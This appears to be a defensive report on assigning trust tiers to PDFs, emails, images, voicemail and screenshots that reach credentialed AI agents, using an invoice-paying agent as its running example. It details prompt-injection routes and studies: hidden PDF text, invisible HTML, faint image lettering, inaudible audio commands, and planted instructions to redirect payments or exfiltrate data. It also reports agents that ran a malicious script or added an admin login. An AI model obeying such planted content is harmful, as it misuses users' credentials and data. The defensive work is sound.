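# Trust tiers for images, audio and documents entering AI agents that hold credentials

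## How an untrusted file can steer an agent that holds credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Some actions, such as a web search, are harmless. To make payments, send emails or change files, the software needs credentials, such as a mailbox password or an access key for a bank's payment service. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and a good deal of it is not plain text. Suppliers send scanned invoices and callers leave voicemails. A trust tier is a class of inputs that share the same limits on what they may influence. For example, a tier for strangers' PDFs might let an agent summarise a file but never let its contents determine where money goes.

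An agent may act on the sentences in a letter, while a word processor does not, which is why ordinary software seldom needs trust tiers for its documents.

### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe an agent as a loop around a growing list of messages. The list starts with a system message from the developer on how the agent should behave and a user message with the task. The software turns the list into one string, adds descriptions of the available tools, and passes everything to the model. The model returns either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool with arguments it chooses. The software makes any requested call, appends the result to the list and queries the model again, until the model returns a reply.

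The model never makes payments itself. It emits text that the software parses as a request, and the software, which holds the credential, can execute the request or decline it. In the most basic design that Costa and colleagues formalise, the software executes every request. Hiding the payment key from the model protects the key from theft, but anyone who controls the model's requests can still use the key.

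Pictures and recordings enter the same loop. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) notes that an agent's input may be text, image or audio, and that the agent often transforms it into a format the model can process. Some models take the pixels or sound directly. Other systems first convert the input to text through steps such as text recognition, transcription or document parsing. Either way, the material joins the user's request in the privileged context, which here means the working text and media of a model whose output can trigger actions or use credentials.

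An agent in a company's accounts department might handle supplier invoices, read a shared mailbox and look suppliers up in the company's register. It also holds a credential for the payment service and can send mail. A clerk types a request to pay this week's invoices for goods that have arrived, and to write to any supplier whose invoice has a problem. In the mailbox, the agent finds a message that appears to come from a known supplier, with three attachments: a PDF invoice with the supplier's logo at the top, a voicemail recording in which a caller mentions that the supplier has changed banks, and a screenshot of the supplier's online portal showing the order as delivered.

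By the time the model requests a payment, its context holds the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, an entry from the register, and three files that anyone with the email address could have sent. The clerk hasn't looked at any of the files. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on seven design dimensions, including how much their inputs can be trusted and what actions they can take. This agent is at the exposed end of both, because it accepts arbitrary data from outside and can change things outside itself.

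The attacker here is a stranger who can write to the mailbox or leave a phone message. They cannot type into the clerk's window or alter the tools or the developer's instructions, but they will notice if money or mail arrives.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is content supplied as data that a model follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the user typing into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an outsider can also attack by planting words in something the application will later fetch for someone else. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and applications they had built themselves. A planted web page has no effect until someone's assistant retrieves it, whereas an email goes straight to the victim, as with the invoice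 mailbox. They also built an early example with the instruction inside an image.

In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It allowed a single crafted email to extract a company's data without anyone clicking on anything, according to Rijo's *Explaining prompt injection* (2026). In July 2026 the security firm Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising tools for producing malicious emails and PDF files aimed at AI agents, some for about $150 a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

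A language model can obey instructions in a stranger's document because it has no separate slot for data. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words or media on which it computes, and predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with how databases work. For years, attackers typed fragments of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into web forms and had the database execute them. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a class of flaw in which a privileged program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, an agent with access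 to a company's bank account could use it on behalf of someone who has no such access but sent the company an invoice.

The software wraps each entry in the message list in tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether those distinctions survive inside the model. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages of neutral text in which only the tags differed. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening and found that the readings depended on the style of the text, while the tags made almost no difference. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the entire conversation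 was wrapped in user tags.

Ye and colleagues also found that this kind of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. Developers train models to rank a user's request above a tool's output, which makes attacks less likely to work, but David C doubts that this training can ever rule them out.

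All of these measurements concern text. They plausibly carry over to a voicemail transcript, which reaches the model as text. Models that process audio or images of scanned pages directly may confuse roles in the same way, but the probe experiments do not test this.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers label data separately for integrity, which concerns whether someone untrusted could have shaped it, and confidentiality, which concerns who may learn it. Neither label determines the other. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. The supplier's invoice is untrusted because an outsider wrote it, but it is also confidential because the company would not want a competitor to see the prices.

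Integrity fails if the voicemail changes the account to which the agent sends money, and confidentiality fails if the agent mails one supplier a list of what the company pays the others. Attacks often combine the two. Costa and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker's email in the inbox induces the agent to forward a private message to an outside address, so untrusted text leads to the leak of private data. Rijo reports that Simon Willison, an independent researcher, named the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": an agent can see private data, reads text written by strangers and can send messages outside. The invoice agent meets all three conditions in normal operation.

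Díaz and colleagues make a similar distinction, but call the two risks rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. They note that both can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent told to "email Mike" may pick the wrong Mike. Trust tiers don't help with that, because every input was trustworthy and the model made the mistake.

### Control flow and data flow

An attack on integrity can change which actions the agent takes, or only the inputs to those actions. Control flow is which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. If text in the PDF leads the agent to make a second payment that the clerk never requested, that is a control-flow attack. Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that untrusted data cannot add, remove or reorder the planned actions.

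A data-flow attack corrupts the arguments of the planned actions, or the answers that determine which branch the plan takes. The clerk asked for one payment and the agent made one payment, as planned, but the money went to the account that the caller gave in the voicemail. The recording doesn't need to contain any words addressed to a machine, because a false account number is enough. This is ordinary invoice fraud, and it would work on a careless human too. Strictly speaking, it is not prompt injection, and Kim and colleagues list it separately as malicious data injection.

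*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines both attacks in a single document. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. If its text enters the context of the planner, the privileged model that decides which tools to call, the instruction can change the plan. Even if it doesn't, the account number can still make a sound plan go wrong. If the agent stores the invoice, either threat can remain inactive until Tuesday, when the user asks for the payment.

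The clerk wants to pay only for goods that have arrived, so the plan includes a branch that pays if the screenshot of the portal shows the order as delivered. A doctored screenshot supplies a false "yes", and the agent makes the payment while still following its plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a web browser, using advertisements that looked like cookie notices. The plan allowed for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which opened the attacker's site.

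A file may also steer an agent without stating anything false. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes judgment manipulation, in which content sways a decision without any injected instruction. This is hard to forbid because an agent that compares offers has to read them. In StakeBench, a benchmark of shopping agents that Rijo describes, altering only a product's image raised the share of runs in which the agent chose that product from 10% to 76.67%.

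Researchers have proposed three designs to keep untrusted content from influencing an agent's choice of actions. The first separates the planner from a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted content, has no tools and only returns values. The second tags each value with a capability, which states where the value came from and what the software may do with it. The third, information flow control, labels data, applies the same labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before each action.

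### AgentDojo and OSWorld

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents under attack in simulated workplaces. Its four environments are an office workspace (with email, calendar and files), a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version contained 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it, such as an email or a web page. Scripts then inspect the state of the simulated environment to check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal was reached. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was reached. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals in version 1.2.1, well over half of them in the office workspace.

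One banking task in AgentDojo resembles the invoice agent's job. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a .txt file, and one of the attacker's goals in that environment is to send as much money as possible to their own account. AgentDojo passes tool results to the model as text and contains no attacks through images or audio. Debenedetti and colleagues listed agents that process images as a possible extension.

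Two other features of AgentDojo affect how well its scores generalize. In 17% of the original cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to achieve the attacker's goal. The invoice agent is nearly always in that position, because its job is to pay people and write to them. And every attacker goal in AgentDojo is an action, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out, so the benchmark does not count an attack whose only effect is a wrong answer. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that text in a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend the hotel would get past even a strictly isolated planner. More generally, Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, observes that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds. A success rate of zero means only that none of the attacks in the set worked.

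*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures skill at operating a computer from the screen. It has 369 tasks on a real desktop, with applications that include a browser, an email program, office software and an image editor. The agent receives a screenshot, a structured description of the windows and buttons, or both. It responds with mouse movements and keystrokes, and a script checks the result. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), copied from the benchmark team's own records, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026. A successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 long workflows across several applications. They take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), and OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

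Agents are harder to secure when they operate a computer through its screen. Software can check a call to send an email because the call names the recipient, but a click at given coordinates might log in, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is on the screen. Plans for computer use are also much longer. When Foerster and colleagues had a planner write complete plans in advance, those for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while those for computer use averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

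However, OSWorld's tasks don't include an attacker. Researchers who want to measure resistance to hostile pictures have to add them, as Foerster and colleagues did with their advertisements. OSWorld also gives the agent only images and text, not audio, and neither benchmark includes anything like the voicemail.

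## What images, recordings and documents can carry unseen

If the clerk opened the supplier's PDF, they would see a logo, a table of goods and an account number. The agent may receive something different, because software often extracts the text from a file before the model reads anything, and the extracted text need not match the page. A model may also read image text too faint for a person to notice, or follow recorded speech that a listener takes for background noise.

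An attacker doesn't need any of this to fool the invoice agent, because nobody at the company looks at the attachments before the agent does. A person could check each file first, but that does little good if the model reads something different from what the person saw.

### PDFs

A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page. Each character has a numeric code, and the font turns the code into a shape. A program that extracts text ignores the shapes and looks up which letter each code stands for, often in a separate table inside the file. This separation helps with search and screen readers, but the PDF standard doesn't require the extracted text to match what appears on the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched the standard for places where the two can differ and confirmed 25.

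In 11 of the 25, the file holds text that the page doesn't show. Three others declare different text for visible characters. Three change the order in which a program reads the words, which in a table could put an amount next to the wrong supplier. The last eight exploit unusual or incomplete font data, which extraction programs interpret differently. A filter that looks for hidden text can catch at most the first 11.

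Liu and Ming tried all 25 gaps on 16 PDF programs. Adobe Acrobat did best but still diverged from its own rendered page on nine. PDFium, the engine in Google Chrome, diverged on 22. They then sent test documents to seven commercial AI services, without access to the models' internals, and made ordinary requests to summarise the file or answer a question about it. Gemini 3 repeated text that wasn't on the visible page for 12 of the 25 gaps, GPT-5.4 did so for 21, and the other five fell in between. Liu and Ming counted a gap if it worked once in ten tries, a generous criterion, but most of those that worked did so at least eight times. When they removed the gap and left the visible page alone, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted answer.

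The planted text consisted of false claims and altered answers, so the experiment measures data-flow attacks. It doesn't show whether a model would obey an instruction that arrived the same way. One service, Kimi K2.6, filtered out most hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible reference code. A few characters are enough for an attacker to alter an account number.

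Exposure depended heavily on the software between the file and the model. GPT-5.4 was open to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was open to 15 through the API and 19 in the web chat. Three Claude models of very different ability had the same 15 gaps, which suggests that they share a PDF reader. Running a model locally didn't help much, since two popular desktop applications were open to 16 and 17.

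Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 gaps on documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, probably because Google's software turned the pages into images and ignored the text layer, the part of the file that programs extract. At 120 pages it was vulnerable to 21 of them, and the user got no sign of the change. A company that tests its agent only on two-page invoices could therefore miss weaknesses that appear when the agent reads a long contract.

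A model may also notice the mismatch and act on the hidden text anyway. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer also contained a sixth problem and requests that an AI solver identify its model, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a line from *The Shining*. Howard asked for a complete answer sheet each time and didn't mention hidden text.

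Neither assistant visibly complied with the odd requests, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes aimed at AI as content, not instructions. Neither added a sixth problem to the control version. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment gives no failure rate. The pattern is still worrying for the invoice agent, because the assistants rejected hidden text that looked like an attack but accepted hidden text that looked like part of the job, as an extra line on an invoice would.

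### Web pages and email

Web pages and most emails use HTML, which can easily contain words that never appear on the screen. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for any AI that read it. Five were invisible to an ordinary reader, and the sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Together, the instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outsider, start another agent and tell the user that a £52 subscription was free.

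Saxton's software dropped two of the six instructions during text extraction: one in an HTML comment, which is a note for programmers, and one in the alt text of an image, which describes the picture for people who can't see it. The other four reached the model looking the same as the text about collection days. He then asked about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and didn't act on them. Afterwards he checked for new files, tasks, mail and agents and found none. He doesn't rely on that result, because the next page will have different wording.

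Another program might have kept the two instructions that Saxton's program dropped. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDFs, describes earlier work in which HTML comments did not appear on the displayed page but stayed in the raw text an agent received. It also cites experiments in which hidden text in academic manuscripts changed the scores AI reviewers gave them.

Criminals already use these hiding places. The email security firm Barracuda reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). In October 2026 it described a phishing campaign in which the same message targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The recipient got a password-protected attachment, and hidden text could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent.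 Barracuda found that attackers often hide such text in HTML comments, invisible styling, zero-width characters or Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish until a program decodes it.

One of Barracuda's examples closely resembles the invoice mailbox case. A hidden block in an invoice email contained instructions for the AI writing the summary to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. An employee would still have to send the money in that case, but an agent with a payment credential could send it without the employee.

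Barracuda didn't state how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino gives no figure for how often the hidden text worked. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million attacks using one kind of hidden-text phishing, but those emails contain harmless filler meant to confuse spam filters and don't try to steer agents. Not all text addressed to AI is hostile. Saxton came across a vendor's documentation with an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first.

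### Images

The simplest attack on a model that takes images as pixels is to write an instruction on the image in plainly readable text. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 document images. In each test, the user asked a question about the document, and the attacker, who controlled only the image, tried to trigger an unrelated tool call. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments. The attacker could query the model up to 1,600 times to refine the wording but had no access to its internals. The attack succeeded in 47% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

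When the text nearly matched the colour of the page, the success rate fell to 0% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but was still 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small lettering had a similar effect, with rates of 5% for GPT-5.5, 7% for Claude and 76% for Gemini. The attacks that worked best on GPT-5.5 and Claude were therefore ones that a person looking at the image would probably have noticed.

Attackers can also alter an image's pixels to influence a model without using any readable words. They need a model's internals to compute the changes, so to attack a commercial model they have to compute them on open models instead, and the results mostly don't carry over. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three such methods on the same commercial models. Two never produced the tool call, and the third produced it in at most 10% of cases. For now, altered pixels are mainly a danger to companies that run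 models whose weights anyone can download.

In July 2026, the security firm DeepKeep demonstrated an attack by placing an image with concealed instructions in a public code repository, as Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*. When a developer asked a model to use the repository and add an information page to a website, the model also added a member login with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access. According to Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, near-white lettering on white and distorted lettering both worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5.

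DeepKeep has shown that the attack is possible, but neither article gives a success rate, so it may have worked nearly every time or only occasionally. DeepKeep's result is hard to reconcile with the 0% that Chen, Tsai and colleagues measured for faint text on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though they tested newer models on a different task.

Distorted lettering can also get past filters that run text recognition on an image and search the result for suspicious instructions. DeepKeep found that skewed text defeated the recognition step, though the model could still read it. Researchers at NVIDIA conveyed commands, including one to delete a file, as sequences of small pictures without any lettering, which left a text filter nothing to search.

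Image files can also hold data that appears only when a tool decodes it, such as the contents of a QR code, a caption in the metadata or bits hidden in the pixel values. In a system with several agents, the decoded text may reach the next agent with no sign that it came from a stranger's picture.

Some models follow instructions in text more readily than instructions written in an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found text attacks about five times as effective as image attacks on GPT-4o. But an attacker can use both at once. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can connect to chat services, and included prompts that warned the model against outside instructions. Against GPT-5.5, text alone never worked, but text with an image worked in 90% of cases. They then sent one message and one image to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro,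 and it downloaded and ran a malicious script.

### Recordings

Two studies from 2026 measured attacks on models that take sound directly, without a transcript, and they assume quite different attackers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker who plays a command while a user is talking to an agent. They disguised the commands in ten ways, overlaid them on ordinary spoken requests and gave the mixtures to 11 models with simulated tools. The attacks did not use the models' internals. On average, the models followed the attacker's command 49% of the time, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite also completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, so it may have understood less.

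Success depended heavily on how the command was disguised. Commands shifted to ultrasonic frequencies worked in 82% of cases and commands in a foreign language in 72%, but whispered commands worked in only 6%. Models completed 76% of users' own requests without an attack but only 25% with one, so many victims would notice that something had gone wrong. Another language model judged the outcomes, which adds some error to all of these figures.

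The researchers also played commands through loudspeakers. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% from straight ahead and 28% from the side. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 trials at distances of two to five metres. On the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial product, a barely perceptible command made the assistant send the user's live location to the attacker. Twenty volunteers who used the phone during attacks seldom noticed the inaudible commands, which worked about 60% of the time. When commands were in dialect, the volunteers might hear a voice but not understand it.

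This threat would matter to the invoice agent if the clerk talked to it in an open office. Someone leaving a voicemail, however, supplies the entire recording and doesn't have to compete with the clerk's voice. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to the voicemail case. The attacker alters a recording that a user later gives to a model, without knowing what the user will ask.

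The attack requires access to the model's architecture and weights. The researchers tested it on 13 open models with user requests that the attacker hadn't seen. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including unauthorised downloads and emails. The alterations resemble the natural echo of a room. The researchers call them imperceptible based on acoustic measurements, but they didn't test this with listeners.

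They then sent only the recordings that had worked on open models to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 41% to 65% of cases. The test favoured the attacker, because the recordings were preselected and the commercial agents were closely related to the open models. The researchers acknowledge that the attack doesn't yet carry over well between model families.

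Transcribing the voicemail first might remove such alterations, since the attacker tunes them to a particular audio model. But it would keep every word the caller spoke and could make those words more dangerous. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that GPT-Audio mini followed injected instructions in 27.3% of cases when they arrived as text and 1.3% when they arrived as speech.

### An inventory of routes for the invoice agent

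Before the company can decide how far to trust the email and its attachments, it needs to list every way they can reach a model. One file may take several routes at once, such as when a service supplies both the extracted text of a PDF and images of its pages.

| Input | Route to the model | What the clerk could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Message text, converted from HTML or raw | Invisible text, comments, zero-width characters, encoded text |
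| Email | Subject, sender's name, names of attachments | Anything the mail program shortens or hides |
| PDF invoice | Extracted text | Hidden text, substituted characters, a changed reading order |
| PDF invoice | Page images, sent to the model directly | Faint, tiny or distorted lettering |
| PDF invoice | Page images, through text recognition | Faint lettering that the program picks up, characters it misreads |
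| PDF invoice | Metadata, alt text, comments, embedded files | Usually all of it |
| Voicemail | Sound, sent to the model directly | Altered audio, speech under noise |
| Voicemail | Transcript | Quiet or foreign speech, words the program gets wrong |
| Portal screenshot | Pixels, sent to the model directly | Faint or distorted lettering, altered pixels |
| Portal screenshot | Text recognition | Faint lettering that the program picks up, characters it misreads |
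| Portal screenshot | Metadata, QR codes and other data that a tool decodes | The decoded text |
| Any of these | A linked web page that the agent opens | Everything on that page, including its invisible text |
| Any of these | A summary or stored note from another agent | The fact that a stranger supplied the content |

An agent that opened the supplier's portal itself would add one more route, because its own screenshots would include whatever the site displayed.

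The company can fill in much of this list by logging exactly what its software passes to the model and comparing that with the original files. If a commercial service doesn't show what it extracts, the company can plant a harmless marker in each hiding place and ask the model what the file contains. Liu and Ming built a four-page test PDF that produced a different result on each of the 16 programs they studied, so a similar file can suggest which kind of PDF reader a service uses. The company should test both long and short documents and repeat the tests after every update, since results can change between versions. GPT-5.4, for instance, was open to 21 of the 25 gaps, while GPT-5.5 was open to 18.

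## Defining the tiers and assigning each input to one

After listing the routes by which files reach its agent, the company has to decide how far to trust what arrives by each. Software needs a label on every piece of data to enforce these decisions, because it can't enforce a rule of thumb such as "be careful with attachments". It also needs a rule for what happens to the labels when the agent combines data, for example by comparing an invoice with the supplier register.

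### Labels and joins

Security engineers arrange labels in a lattice, a set in which some labels are more restrictive than others and any two have a join. The join of labels a and b, written a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything the agent makes from data labeled a and data labeled b gets the label a ⊔ b.

The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, and untrusted is the more restrictive:

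- trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted
- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

If the agent writes a note from a register entry and an invoice, the note is untrusted even if nine-tenths of it came from the register, because an attacker may need only the tenth that came from the invoice.

A confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. A shorter list is more restrictive. Suppose the company has invoices from two suppliers, A and B:

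- invoice from A: {clerk, manager, supplier A}
- invoice from B: {clerk, manager, supplier B}

The agent compares the two invoices. Anyone who reads the comparison learns something about both, so its readers must appear on both lists. The join is the longest list that meets this condition, which is the intersection, {clerk, manager}. The agent may show the comparison to the manager but may not send it to either supplier. Merging the lists would let each supplier see the other's prices.

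The software can track both kinds of label as a pair and join each half separately. Joining a register entry labelled (trusted, {clerk, manager}) with the invoice from A, labelled (untrusted, {clerk, manager, supplier A}), gives (untrusted, {clerk, manager}). The result takes its integrity from the invoice and its readers from the register, so it is more restricted than either source.

Joins give the same result in any order, so the software doesn't have to track the order in which the agent combined its material. A join also never makes a label less restrictive. Only promotion, a deliberate and recorded decision, can do that. The label at the bottom of the lattice is for data that is trusted and that everyone may read. Joining it with any other label leaves the other label unchanged, which matters when someone forgets to label a tool.

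### Who could have changed the content

The integrity label should depend on who could have changed the content before it reached the agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines exposure to untrusted content as any mechanism by which text or images an attacker controls could reach the model. The definition doesn't depend on file format. A plain text file from a stranger is untrusted, while a PDF from the company's accounting system may be trusted if outsiders can't write to the folder that holds it.

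The person who delivers a file is also a poor basis for choosing its tier. When the clerk forwards a supplier's invoice to the agent, the clerk has written only the covering message. The clerk may not even have seen all of the invoice's text, because the text extracted from a PDF can differ greatly from what appears on the page.

OpenAI (2025) gives a similar example in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it for colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The line is in the user's message without quotation marks, but the user probably didn't notice it. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary and ask whether the user meant the last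 line.

Usually nobody knows who changed a file, so the label has to allow for everyone who could have, including the author, anyone who can edit the folder or database where the file sits, and anyone who handles it on the way. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added directions there to turn off two-factor authentication. The supplier register could have the same weakness. If suppliers can update their own bank details through an online form, those fields contain what the suppliers typed, even though the company's own database returns them.

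### The Model Spec's default

The April 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions at five levels: platform, developer, user, guideline and "No Authority". The lowest level covers tool outputs, the assistant's own earlier messages, quoted text, and multimodal data such as images and audio. The Spec's rule on untrusted data also names file attachments. A model must treat any instructions in such material as information, unless someone with authority delegates some of that authority to the material in unquoted text.

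The newest edition of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also noted that OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

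Under this rule, all three attachments in the invoice mailbox start with no authority, which is a sensible default. But the rule assigns authority by format, which is only a rough guide to who wrote the content. A photograph of the clerk's own handwritten instructions has no authority. The rule also gives the clerk's authority to someone else's text if the clerk pastes it in without quotation marks and the model doesn't recognize that another person wrote it. OpenAI asks models to make their best effort to recognize this.

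Delegation can be partial. For example, a developer might pass on a customer's quoted preferences and tell the assistant to use them for style but not substance. If the customer wants every reply to end with a thank-you and any shipping discount granted on request, the assistant should add the thank-you and refuse the discount. Limits like this on what an input may influence define a trust tier.

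OpenAI also tells models to trust some tool outputs more than others. A model should trust an instruction file for coding agents in the working directory more than a text file in the downloads folder, and should not trust a random web page at all. It should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects.

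All of this relies on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that production models don't yet fully meet. More seriously for the invoice agent, the rule covers only instructions, so it doesn't protect against a false account number in the voicemail.

### Microsoft's labels and the GitHub example

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, that uses labels in the software instead of relying on the model. The feature implements the design by Costa and colleagues. Every piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private, or user identity, which is for the most sensitive personal data). When a tool uses labelled content, its result gets the most restrictive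 combination of that content's labels. The software checks the labels before it runs a sensitive tool.

Three confidentiality levels are too few for the invoice agent. The invoices from A and B would both be private. If the company allowed the email tool to send only public data, the agent couldn't write to A about a mistake in A's own invoice. If it allowed private data, the agent could send A the prices that B charges. Reader lists avoid this problem, but the company has to keep the lists up to date.

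Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in repositories. The agent labels every report untrusted, because the company doesn't control who writes them. It also labels each report public or private to match its repository. A report in a private repository is therefore correctly labeled both private and untrusted.

In the example, a file that the agent reads from the repository is trusted and private. Trusting it is reasonable if only employees can add files, but integrity depends on who can write to a repository, and making it private only restricts who can read it. A private repository could still hold a log file from a customer, code from a contractor, or an outside library with its documentation. Files in a public repository can deserve trust if only its maintainers can change them.

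Microsoft's agent could also create the problem itself. The software blocks it from writing a file while untrusted text is in its context, but a person can approve an exception. Text from a stranger's bug report may then end up in a file that the agent later reads as trusted. For the invoice agent, "private means trusted" would fail because anyone can write to the accounts mailbox, even though only staff can read it.

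### Two tiers or several

A scheme with two integrity labels is easy to explain and check because a developer only marks whether each tool accepts untrusted data. But Microsoft acknowledges that the approach can be too cautious, since one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone removes the report from the context.

That may be tolerable for an agent that sorts bug reports. But the invoice agent reads outsiders' documents in every run, and every payment depends on one. With only two labels, the software would have to block all payments or ask the clerk to approve each one. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that frequent requests for confirmation can train users to approve everything, so asking a clerk to approve 40 payments a day would provide little protection.

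With more tiers, the company can treat a supplier it has paid for years differently from an unknown sender. But staff have to maintain every boundary, and each one is another place to make a mistake. Ranking senders also ignores that a sender can be reliable on one subject and not on another. Supplier A is a good source on its own prices, but not on supplier B's bank details. Even a message from A about its own bank details needs a separate check, because fraudsters often fake such messages.

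A reasonable test is whether the company would let the agent do something different with data in the new tier. If not, the tier adds work and no protection. By this test, the invoice agent needs four:

- The instruction tier contains the developer's instructions and the clerk's own words. Only this tier can set the agent's task.
- The record tier contains data that only authorised staff can change. It can supply values such as account numbers, but the agent doesn't follow instructions in it.
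- The known-sender tier contains material from outsiders whose identity the company has checked. It can supply what the company expects from that sender, such as the amount on an invoice.
- The stranger tier contains everything else. The agent can have it summarised or point it out to the clerk.

These tiers form a chain, so the join of any two is the less trusted one.

### Screenshots and microphones with several sources

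Some inputs have more than one author. Suppose the agent opens the supplier's portal and takes a screenshot. The browser drew the address bar, the supplier wrote the order status, and an unknown advertiser supplied the banner beside it. If the software gives the image a single label, it must use the join of the three sources' tiers, so the advertisement puts the whole screenshot in the stranger tier.

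The company can do better by splitting the input before it is combined into one image. The browser has the page's address and can pass it on as text. It also tracks which site each part of the page came from, so the software can extract the order status from the supplier's part alone and label it separately. That part may still contain customer comments or other material from outsiders.

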